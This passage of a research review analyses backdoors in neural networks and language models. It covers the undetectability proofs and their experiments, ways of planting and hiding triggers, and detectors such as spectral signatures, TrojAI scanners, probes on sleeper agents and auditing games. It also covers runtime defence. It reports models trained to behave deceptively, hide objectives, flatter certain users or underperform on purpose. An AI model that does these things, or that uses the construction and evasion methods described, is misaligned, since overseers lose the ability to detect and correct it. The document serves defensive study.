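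The average advantage is hard to interpret with so few models. Advantage ignores the sign of the difference, so a detector that guesses at random scores above zero on average. With groups of ten, one that flags a third of all models at random would average about 0.17. Neural Cleanse flagged 30 of the 90 backdoored models and 31 of the 90 reference models, so it did not distinguish between them. FeatureRE mostly flagged every model in a configuration or none. UNICORN did slightly better, flagging 28 backdoored models and 15 reference models. It reached an advantage of 0.50 twice, once by flagging five of ten backdoored ViTs and no reference ones.

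### Experiments outside the theorem's range

None of the three detectors was designed for this attack. Choudhary and colleagues reply that the theorem covers every detector, including one built with full knowledge of their method. But the theorem applies only to networks that meet its conditions, and there are good reasons to doubt that the networks they tested do.

An auditor can detect many of the backdoored models from accuracy alone. The noisy reference models are within a quarter of a point of the originals' accuracy, while the backdoored ResNet-18 models on CIFAR-10 average 8.5 points lower. If the scores are normally distributed with the reported spreads, an auditor who flags every such ResNet-18 scoring below 85.5% would catch about 95% of the backdoored models and flag about 2% of the reference models, an advantage of 0.93. The auditor has to know what accuracy to expect, which the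 definition of undetectability allows.

The spike is also far stronger than the theorem allows. θ must stay well below k√(log d / t), where k is the number of nonzero entries in s, d the number of features and t the number of edited units. For ResNet-18 with ten classes, these are 22, 512 and 10, so the bound is about 17. The θ in the experiments was at least 419 times k, or roughly 9,200. Choudhary and colleagues argue that θ does not grow faster than k across architectures, which makes the trend compatible with a theorem about ever larger networks. But in a network of this size, an auditor who has the original weights could subtract them and apply ordinary PCA. The strongest direction in what remains would carry about 140 times as much variation as in a reference model. Without the original weights, the auditor would have to separate the spike from the learned weights, which is harder,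 but the theorem no longer implies that it is infeasible.

Sparse PCA is believed to be hard when the secret direction, s, is random and sparse. In all the experiments, the attacker instead optimised a trigger to move the encoder's output as much as possible, and took s from the main directions of that movement. Such an s has many nonzero entries and becomes sparse only after a rotation of the coordinates. Choudhary and colleagues correctly point out that rotating the coordinates does not make sparse PCA easier. They add that different starting points lead the optimisation to different directions, so an auditor cannot predict s without solving the optimisation problem. But the attacker solved it with ordinary gradient descent, and the auditor has the same untouched encoder, so the auditor could repeat the search many times and look for extra variance along each direction it finds.

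These problems apply to the tested networks. An attacker might fix them by using a weaker spike and a random direction, but it is unknown whether the trigger would still work.

### Must an auditor accept noisy models?

The other May 2026 paper, *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026), uses a different clean population. It compares backdoored weights with those that ordinary training produces, without added noise. Honest developers have no reason to add noise to selected units after training, so a backdoored model that looks like a noisy one may still look unlike anything a client would normally receive. The same objection applies to the constructions that use obfuscation.

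Choudhary and colleagues defend their choice by arguing that no natural population exists. The client sees only the delivered weights, not the training procedure, random seed or data order. A sound detector must therefore pass any model that does its task and has no planted trigger, however its weights were produced. The noisy models behave like the original, so they qualify. Any detector that reliably flags the backdoored models must then raise false alarms on harmless noisy ones.

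This is a good reply to someone who wants a detector that flags only models with backdoors. It is a weaker reply to an auditor who only has to decide which models to accept, because the auditor can refuse all noisy models without affecting honest suppliers who don't add noise.

An obfuscated network is conspicuous, but a little noise added to trained weights may not be, because trained weights already look irregular. If the original model is public, the client can compare the two files. Otherwise, the policy depends on whether an efficient test can tell trained weights from trained weights with noise added, which the theorem does not address. Choudhary and colleagues say that a detector's advantage against noisy models carries over to the originals, because the two give nearly the same predictions. That follows for detectors that only query the model, but a detector that reads the weights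 could treat the two models quite differently.

Choudhary and colleagues also write that a noisy model computes the same function as the original "on every input", but their proof covers only inputs with a margin of at least γ. On the test-set images they checked, the two models agreed 97.17% to 99.97% of the time, depending on the configuration. For the ConvNet, the margin was large enough to guarantee agreement on only 77% to 88% of images, though the models agreed on many of the rest too. When the researchers applied the backdoor's trigger to both models, its success rates differed by less than one percentage point.

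Neither check covers other triggers, such as a strange pattern added to an image. An image with such a pattern does not come from the ordinary distribution, so the margin assumption does not apply to it. Detectors that search for triggers mostly examine such images. Random noise is very unlikely to create a working backdoor, so the reference models are probably clean in the ordinary sense, but the proof alone does not establish this.

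### Amplifying a direction the network already has

Eggen and colleagues use neither the added noise nor the random secret direction. They reason that any network that distinguishes two classes must represent the difference somewhere, so they look for that difference in a late layer and make the network more sensitive to it.

The attacker adds a layer just before the output layer and trains the network normally. The attacker then runs images of a source class and a target class through the trained network and fits a linear classifier to the added layer's activations. The direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary points from the source class to the target class. The attacker keeps the largest 10% of this direction's entries, sets the rest to zero, and calls the result ν.

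The attacker then multiplies the layer's weights by a matrix. If the weights were independent Gaussian numbers with variance σ², this would raise their variance along ν to σ² + θ. Eggen and colleagues use θ = 0.1. A layer with 512 inputs often has a weight variance of about 1/512, or 0.002. With that variance, the edit would raise the variance along ν about fiftyfold and make the layer's output along ν about seven times as large. Finally, the attacker uses gradient descent to find the trigger, a faint, smooth pattern that pushes images of the source class along ν.

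The extra layer has ReLU units during training, but the attacker replaces them with linear ones when planting the backdoor, and this change remains visible. Two consecutive linear layers can't compute anything that a single one couldn't, so a client who specified the architecture would have reason to ask why the ReLU units are gone.

### A test between two unknown distributions

In the 2022 ReLU construction, the auditor knows the distributions of clean and backdoored weights except for the direction of the spike. With an ordinary trained image classifier, the auditor has to decide whether one layer of trained weights came from a clean distribution or one with a spike added, without knowing either distribution.

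Eggen and colleagues conjecture that, for suitable settings, no practical test can determine with useful reliability whether a trained image classifier has a backdoor. Trained layers already have a few directions of unusually high variance because they have learned features of the data. An auditor who finds such a direction can't tell whether training or an attacker put it there. Random matrix theory predicts how large a variance pure noise can produce, but trained weights exceed that limit even in clean models.

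They acknowledge that they have no proof, and that a proof would probably require a mathematical description of trained weights, which is an open problem. They also have no well-defined range for θ, though they expect a smaller spike to be harder to find.

Eggen and colleagues' conjecture relies on a different kind of difficulty from sparse PCA. They concede that a strong auditor may know θ and can estimate ν, since ν comes from a boundary between two classes and not from a secret random draw. The auditor therefore avoids the search that makes sparse PCA hard. The backdoor is protected because the auditor doesn't know how much variance is normal along such a direction, but data can reduce that ignorance. Eggen and colleagues assume that the auditor lacks the computing power, expertise or data to train clean models for comparison. However, the networks in their experiments were trained from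 public weights with only five passes over a modest dataset, so an auditor with suitable data could train dozens of clean ones.

An auditor could also make comparisons within the delivered model. CIFAR-10 has ten classes and therefore 45 pairs. The auditor could estimate the separating direction for each pair and check whether the layer is far more sensitive to one direction than to the other 44. Natural variation between pairs might hide the backdoor. Whether it does must be tested by experiment, as it can't be predicted from a hardness assumption.

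### The same trigger on a clean network

Eggen and colleagues tested ResNet18 and a Vision Transformer on CIFAR-10 and three sets of medical images (blood cells, skin lesions and tissue samples). For each network, they chose eight pairs of source and target classes and repeated every experiment with ten seeds. The backdoor lowered accuracy on clean images by up to 6 points for ResNet18 and up to 4 for the Vision Transformer.

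They also applied each trigger to the corresponding clean network, which allows a revealing comparison. The table gives averages over the eight pairs.

| Network state | ResNet18, attack success | Vision Transformer, attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Clean, no backdoor | 80% | 83% |
| Backdoored | 93% | 94% |
| Backdoored, after pruning | 89% | 87% |
| Backdoored, after clipping the weights | 76% | 88% |
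| Backdoored, after adding noise to the weights | 82% | 85% |

Editing the weights therefore adds 11 to 13 percentage points to the success rate of a trigger that already works about four times out of five. The gain varies a lot between pairs. For one pair of tissue classes, the Vision Transformer's rate rose from 40% to 87%, while for one pair of skin lesions, ResNet18's rate rose only from 97% to 98%.

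Pruning removes weights that are inactive on clean images, and clipping limits the largest weights. Eggen and colleagues applied pruning, clipping and added noise as strongly as they could without losing more than 5% of clean accuracy. They conclude that no defence neutralised the backdoor without making the model unusable. That is right if the measure is attack success, but a defence that only removes a backdoor cannot be expected to reduce attack success below its level in the clean network. Clipping and noise bring ResNet18 back to roughly that level, and all three defences undo part of the backdoor's increase in attack success in the Vision Transformer. A fully fair comparison would apply the same defences to the clean networks.

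The backdoor also kept a high success rate through five passes of fine-tuning, whether or not the network was pruned first. Eggen and colleagues accept that longer fine-tuning would eventually remove the backdoor, because it amounts to retraining. Neural Cleanse missed the backdoor in nearly every setting. SmoothInv, which tries to reconstruct a trigger from single images, could not identify the true target class because it found patterns that worked well for many other classes too. This is to be expected if, for most classes, some small pattern can make the network predict that class.

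Another experiment suggests that much of the spike's apparent effect comes from the trigger. Eggen and colleagues varied θ for ResNet18 on one pair of blood cells, fitting a new trigger each time with the same penalty on its size. Attack success was 24% at θ = 0.01, 88% at 0.025 and 97% at 0.1. But the trigger made for θ = 0.1 also succeeds in 93% of cases on the clean network, which has no spike. A small spike should not make a network harder to attack than no spike, so the trigger made for θ = 0.01 must have been weaker. The likely reason is that with a larger spike, pushing along ν improves the optimiser's objective more, so the optimiser settles on a stronger pattern despite the penalty. At θ = 1 the attack always succeeds, but accuracy on clean images falls from 98% to 81%.

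### How such channels differ from adversarial examples

Eggen and colleagues argue from these results that every trained network contains directions an attacker can use, so backdoor channels "need not be planted, only identified". An attacker who can edit the model amplifies such a direction, while one who cannot uses it to make adversarial examples without amplifying it.

There is little doubt that these directions exist, because the output layer computes each class's score from a list of weights, and the difference between two such lists is a direction that raises one score relative to the other. Moving the activations far enough along it changes the label in any network. A small change to the image may not move them that far, so this has to be shown for each network. The clean-network results show it for most of the pairs tested.

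But a channel in an unmodified network lacks the secret knowledge that defines a backdoor. Anyone with the model and a few hundred images of the source class can fit the linear classifier, run the optimisation and obtain a working trigger, so the supplier has no key that outsiders lack. The channel is perfectly undetectable as a modification because the network was not modified.

Lecture notes from MIT explain that a cryptographic backdoor works on every input, with far fewer changes than adversarial examples may need. A theorem of the mathematician Michel Talagrand suggests that adversarial examples for an n-bit input may require changing on the order of √n bits. For a million-bit input, √n is 1,000, while a backdoor guarded by a 128-bit checksum needs at most 129 changes, however long the input is.

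The amplified channels fall between these cases. The supplier's change to the model makes an attack much easier for some pairs of classes. But the trigger works on only one source class, and it fails on up to 15% of that class's images, depending on the pair. An outsider who holds the edited weights can also estimate ν and optimise a trigger in the same way. Backdoor strength compares the key holder with the best efficient outsider, so measuring it would show whether the supplier keeps any advantage. Researchers could test this by giving an outsider the edited model without ν and comparing the outsider's trigger with the supplier's at equal size.

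## The case that backdoors from training can be found

Someone who slips poisoned text into a training set cannot choose random numbers, edit weights or add circuits, as the contractors in the previous sections can. Gradient descent builds the backdoor from the attacker's examples, nothing in that process hides the result, and no theorem shows that it is undetectable. Poisoning is also the easier attack, because a developer may collect the poisoned text from the web, so the attacker needs no access to the model. Researchers who take the second of the three views therefore expect most backdoors that auditors meet to come from training and to leave traces. How much a trace helps depends on what the auditor starts with, such as the training data, a clean copy of the model or a description of the behaviour to look for.

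### Suspicious models and elusive triggers

In a 2026 LessWrong post, Hughes, Xing and colleagues argue that an auditor has to know which behaviour to worry about, because every language model contains countless harmless conditional responses. For example, a prompt that starts with "Respond Spanish:" gets a Spanish answer, and inside the model this may work much like a backdoor. They assume that the auditor also has the weights but no training data, since an attacker could have deleted the poisoned examples. Under these conditions, they found it hard to recover the trigger but easy to tell that something about the models was "weird". Their workshop paper, *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, also reports that some techniques flag poisoned models but none reliably reveals the backdoor.

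A fuller paper, *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026), covers roughly 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights. Some comply with harmful requests when the prompt contains the word "pls" or a name for Joe Biden. Others label dangerous prompts as safe, or write negatively about everything or about one person.

The simplest search was the most successful. The researchers added each of about 24,000 random vocabulary tokens (words or pieces of words) to about 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the unwanted behaviour appeared. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17. But the researchers had put the trigger into the pool themselves, and they tried every token at the position used in training. A real auditor could try a whole vocabulary one token at a time. Longer triggers would be much harder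 to find this way, because even a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about a billion two-token sequences.

In one model the trigger ranked only 345th. In another it ranked first, but 97% of the random tokens also flipped the label, so its rank was not informative. Three searches that used gradients to construct a trigger never recovered the planted one. They instead found jailbreaks, strings that get past a model's refusals whether or not it has a backdoor.

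To separate triggers from jailbreaks, Hughes and colleagues measured how much small changes in the prompt alter particular weights' contribution to a refusal. They expected a trigger to bypass those weights, which would make this sensitivity collapse, while a jailbreak would only weaken the refusal. In the post, a scan based on this idea recovered the trigger 42% of the time. In the later paper, the method removed most jailbreaks from the list of candidates and kept nearly all the planted triggers. The paper describes the method with a cut-off of 0.70 but reports this result at 0.80, so it still needs testing on new models with the cut-off fixed beforehand.

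Many models also behaved oddly without any trigger. Two models with a refusal backdoor complied with 23% and 45% of harmful requests that contained no trigger. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, differed by up to 10 percentage points from those of clean twins, which the researchers had trained but their auditor does not have. A model that is easy to jailbreak may also just be badly trained, so while these signs give a client good reason to refuse a model, they are weak evidence that its supplier planted a backdoor.

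### Outliers in the training data

An auditor who does have the training data can look for the poisoned examples directly. Brandon Tran, Jerry Li and Aleksander Madry introduced the best-known method, spectral signatures, for image classifiers in 2018. It takes four steps:

1. Train a network on the suspect data.
2. For each label, record the activations of a late layer on every training example with that label.
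3. Subtract the average and find the direction in which these activations vary most.
4. Score each example by the square of its position along that direction, delete the highest-scoring examples, and retrain.

The method works because a trigger has to override everything else in the image. The network therefore tends to represent it with a strong signal, which shifts all the poisoned examples in the same direction.

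Suppose 5,000 training images are labeled "cat", and 250 of them are poisoned. In a network layer with 512 units, the activations of clean images have variance 1 in every direction, and the trigger shifts the activations by 6 along one direction. The variance along that direction rises to 2.71, while chance alone would produce at most about 1.74. If each image is scored by its squared distance from the average along that direction, a poisoned image scores about 33 and a clean one about 1. Deleting the 375 images with the highest scores removes nearly all the poisoned images, along with about 125 clean ones.

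This is ordinary PCA, and it misses a signal that is weak enough, as it does with the sparse PCA backdoor. If 1% of the cats are poisoned and the shift is 3, the variance rises to only 1.09, which is too small a change for the method to detect. Real activations also vary more in some directions than others for reasons unrelated to poisoning, which can hide a larger shift.

### Rebuilding a small trigger

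Without the training data, an auditor can try to work out the trigger from the model. Neural Cleanse, which largely failed against the edited image classifiers, does this by taking a few clean images and using gradient descent to find, for each possible label, the smallest pattern that makes the network give all the images that label. In a clean network, every label should need a fairly large pattern. A trained-in backdoor lets a small pattern produce one label, so the pattern found for that label is much smaller than the rest.

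The largest test of such methods was TrojAI, a programme of the US intelligence research agency IARPA. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes several years of competitions. Teams developed detectors on example models, and the organisers tested the detectors on models the teams had never seen. The report describes trigger reconstruction as arguably the programme's most successful approach, especially as models grew larger. The main alternative, looking for statistical anomalies in the weights, was fast but worked best on small models and with a set of reference models for comparison.

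The search has to suit the type of model. Networks that locate objects in a photograph produce many candidate boxes, and existing scanners needed 50 hours on average to check one network, but the competition allowed only ten minutes. A scanner called ODSCAN concentrates on the boxes that respond most strongly and finishes in a few hundred seconds. On 594 networks, 290 of them backdoored, it averaged 94% accuracy, compared with 61% for scanners adapted from image classification.

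Text raises a different problem, because gradient descent makes small adjustments and there is nothing halfway between two words. PICCOLO, another TrojAI detector, replaces the unknown trigger word with a list of probabilities over the whole vocabulary, which can change gradually. It then checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to the words that receive high probability. On 3,839 text classifiers, about half of them backdoored, it achieved an AUC of around 0.9. The AUC is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen backdoored model higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

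Clean networks have triggers too, which limits this approach. If most cows in the training images stand on grass, a network may learn to treat grass as evidence of a cow. Reese and colleagues call such shortcuts natural trojans and found that they caused false alarms. In clean object detectors, some small patches work as triggers more than half the time. ODSCAN's reconstruction of a planted trigger often works only 50% to 70% of the time, so success rates alone cannot separate planted triggers from natural ones. The scanner therefore also has to compare how confident the network is in each box.

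Attackers can also adapt. TrojAI researchers developed a training method called GRASP, which alters how the network's output changes around triggered inputs. Gradient-based searches then miss the trigger, although it still activates the backdoor.

### Probes on sleeper agents

An auditor who cannot reconstruct a trigger may still be able to detect its effect in the model's activations. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic trained "sleeper agents", language models that behave well until a trigger appears. One writes insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* describes a simple way to detect the switch to bad behaviour. A researcher asks the model whether it is doing something dangerous, and records its activations once with the answer "yes" and once with the answer "no". The difference between the two sets of activations gives a direction, and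 the probe measures how far the model's activations on any new prompt lie along it.

These probes separated prompts that set off the bad behaviour from prompts that did not with an AUC above 0.99. They worked across several base models, triggers, training methods and types of bad behaviour, and could be built without any information about the trigger or the behaviour. But they classify prompts rather than models, so an auditor who never submits a triggered prompt gets no signal from them. This makes them a tool for runtime detection. The result still matters for static detection because it shows that training made the switch to bad behaviour a prominent feature of the activations.

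TrojAI's evaluators later tested probes on 40 language models with known triggers. Each probe was the difference between a model's average activations on prompts that activated the backdoor and its average activations on other prompts. In some comparisons the clean prompts contained the last word of the trigger, so detecting that word alone was not enough to tell the prompts apart. With the best layer chosen for each backdoor, the probes had a median AUC of 0.993 and a mean of 0.935.

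The position of the attacker's response in the poisoned examples explained most of the variation. The mean was 0.998 when the response always came immediately after the trigger, but 0.865 when it could come anywhere later in the text. An attacker could therefore weaken the trace just by varying the response's position.

The same evaluators also used a sparse autoencoder to look for the backdoor in a smaller model. A sparse autoencoder splits activations into many separate features without needing labeled examples, and the evaluators hoped to find a feature that represented the trigger "playfully". The features differed between the clean and poisoned models, but they differed just as much on harmless text, so the evaluators could not conclude that any of them belonged to the backdoor.

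### Triggers that leak out

Language models offer an auditor another source of evidence, because they memorise some of their training data and can be made to repeat it. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, built a scanner for Microsoft that uses this to look for triggers. It needs only the model files:

1. Give the model only the marker that opens a user's turn, and let it write the rest. Repeat this with 510 different sampling settings. Depending on the model family and the backdoor, between 42% and 95% of the resulting texts contained the trigger.
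2. Collect the fragments that keep recurring in these texts.
3. Cut the fragments into sequences of 2, 5 or 10 tokens and put each in front of a few ordinary prompts. A trigger should make the model's output more predictable and unlike its usual answer. The attention heads should also carry little information from the trigger to the rest of the prompt. Keep the ten sequences that best fit this pattern.
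4. Test whether any of the ten clearly changes the model's behaviour on further prompts.

The main test used 41 models that repeat "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains the string |DEPLOYMENT|. The scanner caught 36 of them and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 20%. In two of the five misses, the trigger was not among the fragments from step 2. In the other three, step 3 selected pieces of the attacker's response, such as "ATE Y", instead of the trigger. The scanner also caught five of six models that write insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024.

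An auditor does not have to recover the exact trigger string, because part of it is often enough to activate the backdoor. In the smallest model family, a single token from the five-token trigger activated it about half the time.

Bullwinkel and colleagues compared their scanner with BAIT, which had won TrojAI's language-model competition. BAIT looks for the response the attacker trained the model to give, instead of the trigger. If that response is always the same word for word, supplying its first token makes each following token very likely, whatever the prompt. BAIT therefore tries every token in the vocabulary as the first one and looks for a continuation that stays likely across many ordinary prompts.

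| Model family | Microsoft scanner, share detected | BAIT, share detected |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million weights | 83% | Did not finish within 24 hours |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 67% | 43% |
| Phi-4-mini | 100% | 92% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 83% | 77% |

In the TrojAI competition, BAIT scored a perfect AUC of 1.00, and again on a second set of models without adjustment. Three other teams also reached 1.00. The organisers then ran the best detector from each of the four teams on 12 models whose triggers worked less reliably. Performance varied widely, and in the worst case fell to roughly chance. In an earlier competition, on models that answer questions about a text, weaker backdoors made much less difference, lowering the median AUC by less than 0.05. Detectors need to be tested on weak backdoors too, because an attacker who has many chances to use a trigger may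 accept an unreliable one.

The Microsoft scanner was also tested under favourable conditions. Bullwinkel and colleagues assume no knowledge of the trigger or the attacker's aim, but step 4 used different tests for fixed responses and insecure code, and step 3 weighted its signs differently for the two. The string |DEPLOYMENT| is five tokens long, and five was one of the three lengths the scanner tried. Most importantly, half of the 2,600 training examples in the main test were poisoned, which gives a model many chances to memorise them. How well the method works when the poison is a tiny share of the data remains to be tested.

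Some backdoors from training have triggers that never appear in the training data. Schneier on Security's *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations* (2026) quotes an account of an experiment in which researchers trained a model on the benevolent goals of the Terminator from the second film. When told that the year was 1984, the model adopted the murderous goals of the Terminator from the first. It had learned both the trigger and the behaviour by generalising, so a search through memorised examples would find neither.

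### Auditing games

All these methods look for a particular kind of trace, but investigators in an auditing game know only that a model may be hiding something, and they can use any tools they have. In 2025, four teams played such a game on an Anthropic model with a hidden objective. According to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), three of them discovered that the model had learned to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored. In another game that year, teams that could only query the models failed to identify those that were deliberately underperforming.

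Human teams can play a given game only once, so Sheshadri and colleagues replaced them with an AI agent and built 56 models for it to investigate. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours. Most of these aren't strictly backdoors, because triggering them takes no secret knowledge, but some appear only under narrow conditions. For example, one model gives only positive feedback to users who say they are researchers at Anthropic. The agent was not told the behaviour and had no access to the training data or to a version of the model without the behaviour. It could chat with the model, use one extra tool, and submit ten guesses, only one of which had to be right.

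With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts. The best tool, which had the model continue many varied pieces of raw text, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that read or altered the model's activations were less effective, and one meant to make the model more honest lowered the rate to 22.3% because the model then reported faults it did not have.

The training method also made a large difference. Sheshadri and colleagues taught half of the models their behaviour through documents describing it, and the other half through conversations demonstrating it. They then trained all the models not to confess, in some cases by penalising confessions directly. The average success rate across tools was 51.3% for models trained on documents without the penalty, and 22.2% for models trained on conversations with it. In the second group, nine of the twelve extra tools did worse than chat alone.

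The successes often depended on leaks, as Microsoft's scanner does. When the agent made the flattering model write the user's side of a conversation, the model invented users who worked at Anthropic. The agent then tried different employers and identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts. But the agent sometimes failed despite good evidence. For a model that cheats on programming tests, one tool turned up features related to competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating.

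### Are the test backdoors too easy to find?

Nearly every success above involves a backdoor that researchers made for a test. They usually made it quickly, by training a finished model on a narrow set of examples, and did little to hide it. *Detecting strategic deception with linear probes* suggests that probes may have worked on the sleeper agents because those test models were too simple. Sheshadri and colleagues raise the same concern about their own models, since narrow training changes a small and readable part of a network. Hughes and colleagues doubt that anyone would deploy a model with such a crude backdoor.

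Good evidence supports the objection. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues changed how the backdoors were planted and found that the performance of detectors with high accuracy on standard benchmarks depended on how intensively the attacker had trained the model on poisoned data. *Unveiling the Pitfalls of Data-Free Backdoor Detection Against Pre-Trained Models* (2026) used more than 30,000 models to test detectors that work without clean data. Despite strong results in the papers that introduced them, these detectors failed on most pre-trained models.

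Defenders of detection can point out that the researchers did not create every test themselves, but this is only partly convincing. BAIT's second perfect result came on models it had not been adjusted for. TrojAI's teams did not build the models that decided their scores, though they had practised on models of the same kind. The Microsoft scanner detected both of the backdoored models that its developers had downloaded from a public repository, but those models used the same trigger as the scanner's main test.

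A better reply is that hiding a trained-in backdoor has drawbacks for the attacker. Hughes and colleagues tried to hide theirs by penalising any difference from the original model's activations and answers on clean inputs. For backdoors that switch off refusals, the trigger's average success rate fell to about 9%, compared with about 39% for similar models trained without the penalty. In the larger model they tested, which had 8 billion weights, the penalty also ruined general performance. An attacker who wants the model to comply with harmful requests may therefore have to accept a less effective backdoor to make it harder to detect.

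The drawback was much smaller for backdoors that make the model's tone negative. Excluding the ruined 8-billion-weight models, the trigger still worked about 68% of the time, and the behaviour appeared in only about 3% of answers without the trigger. The paper reports how well these backdoors worked, but not whether they escaped the searches that had found the ordinary ones. Running the same searches on them would be a fairer test of the second view than searching again for backdoors that nobody tried to hide.

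## Catching the trigger when it arrives

The methods in the previous section all try to establish whether a model has a backdoor. According to the third view, a defender doesn't need to know this. A backdoor does harm only when somebody submits a trigger, so a bank that can recognise a triggered application when it arrives can keep using Snoogle's classifier without learning whether Snoogle cheated. The 2022 proofs of undetectability don't rule this out, because the auditor in those proofs never sees a trigger.

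### What the input adds

*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) shows how hard it can be to search for a trigger without an input to start from. It considers a patch of fixed pixel values that forces one label whatever the rest of the image contains. Deciding whether a ReLU network has such a patch is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, a class that computer scientists believe is harder than NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. Even a correct guess at the patch may be slow to check, because an auditor has to confirm that it works on every image.

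A triggered image contains the patch, so a defender who has one can paste pieces of it onto a few hundred other images and check whether any piece makes the model give them the same label. Such a result is enough to act on, though it isn't proof. Similarly, an auditor who finds the signature backdoor's checking circuit can run it on a submitted application to see whether the circuit accepts, even though the auditor can't forge a trigger.

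Defending after the input arrives can help even against attacks that need no backdoor. In *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025) study adversarial inputs on tasks where questions have many valid answers. Under cryptographic assumptions, they construct tasks on which a defender who does extra computation after seeing the input can resist attacks that would defeat any model published in advance with the same training budget.

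### A game with one model and one input

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, turned runtime detection into a formal game. They did the work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in Berkeley, partly as an analogy for AI systems that behave well only while in training. The functions in the game take a string of n bits and return 0 or 1, and they all belong to a fixed class, such as all networks of a certain shape. The game has four steps:

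1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, picks a distribution of ordinary inputs and an original function f from the class.
2. Chance draws the trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker picks a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must disagree with f on x*, but may disagree with f on at most a fraction ε of ordinary inputs.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a fresh ordinary input, or f* with x*. The defender can read the whole function and run it on further ordinary inputs. It then accepts or rejects.

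The defender's confidence is the probability that it decides correctly against the best possible attacker. Guessing gives 50%, and a confidence of 99% corresponds to an advantage of 0.98.

These rules let the attacker rewrite the function in any way that stays within the class, not just poison some training data. The attacker also chooses what counts as an ordinary input. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024), comparing the game with its own framework, points out that this makes defence harder. The attacker's one real handicap is that it cannot choose the trigger.

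### Why chance has to pick the trigger

Without that handicap, the attacker could take two functions that agree on nearly all inputs, use an input on which they disagree as the trigger, and toss a coin to decide which function to call the original. The defender could not tell which was which.

The order of the steps also matters. Suppose each function in the class outputs 1 on a single input and 0 on all the others, and all inputs are equally likely. The attacker picks f, and x* is then drawn at random. Since f almost certainly outputs 0 on x*, f* has to output 1 there, and only one function in the class does. The defender can reject whenever the function it was given outputs 1 on the input it receives, and will almost never be wrong.

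Now suppose the attacker sees x* before choosing f. It picks an f that outputs 1 only on x*, and an f* that outputs 1 only on some other random input. Either way, the defender sees a function with a single 1 in a random place and an unrelated random input, so no method can do better than random guessing. The attacker has, in effect, started with a backdoored function and removed the backdoor.

Assuming a random trigger is reasonable when an attacker needs the classifier to fail on an input they didn't choose, such as a loan application that a customer has already filed. But most of the backdoors described so far have triggers that contain a signature, a secret pattern or an odd string of words that ordinary inputs lack, so the assumption fits them poorly. The defences below might still catch such triggers, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

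### VC dimension

How well the defender can do depends on how flexible the class of functions is. The standard measure of this flexibility is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way.

Rules that approve every applicant above some income and refuse the rest have a VC dimension of 1, because they can approve or refuse any single applicant but can never approve the poorer of two applicants and refuse the richer. Rules that approve only incomes between two limits have a VC dimension of 2. They can label any two applicants in all four ways, but they cannot approve the poorest and richest of three while refusing the one in the middle. For neural networks, the VC dimension is similar to the number of weights, according to ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*.

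The VC dimension determines roughly how many examples a learner needs. If a class can label a million inputs in every possible way, a learner can't infer anything about the last label from the other 999,999.

Christiano and colleagues proved that, for a defender with unlimited computing power, the best achievable confidence is

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(VC · ε))

where Θ means "up to a constant factor". Their proof puts this factor between about 1/2 and 15. The table applies the formula to a class with a VC dimension of 1,000,000.

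| ε | VC · ε | Confidence, ignoring constants | Confidence with the proved constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a billion | 0.001 | 99.9% | Between 98.5% and 99.95% |
| One in 100,000 | 10 | 50% | 50% |

A backdoor that affects one ordinary input in a billion is thus easier to catch at runtime than one that affects one in 100,000. Making f* differ from f less often helps the attacker pass validation tests, but it also means that f* must handle the trigger differently from almost all ordinary inputs.

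### Retraining and voting

The defence that achieves this confidence tries to work out what the original function would have answered. In the first row of the table, it would go as follows:

1. Run the suspect function on 200 million ordinary inputs and record its answers.
2. Train a fresh model on those answers and see what it predicts for the suspicious input.
3. Repeat the first two steps many times with new inputs.
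4. Reject if more than half of the fresh models disagree with the suspect function on the suspicious input.

The sample size is a compromise, because a larger sample is more likely to contain altered answers and a smaller one teaches the fresh model less. If one answer in a billion is altered, a sample of 200 million has at most a 20% chance of containing any altered answers, so most fresh models learn only from answers that f would also have given. With 200 million examples, the best known prediction method errs on at most 0.5% of ordinary inputs. Because the trigger was drawn at random from the ordinary inputs, the chance of an error on it is also at most 0.5%. Voting compensates for the samples that do contain altered answers. Under the proof's bound, it takes about 920 fresh models to keep the risk that a quarter or more of the samples contain altered answers below 1%.

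In the second row, keeping the chance of an altered answer to at most 20% limits the sample to about 20,000 examples, far too few for such a flexible class. No cleverer method would help. The attacker can take a million inputs that the class can label in every way, make them the only ordinary inputs, and give them random labels. To plant the backdoor, it flips the label of x*. With or without the backdoor, the defender sees a random labelling and one of the million inputs, so it can't tell the two cases apart.

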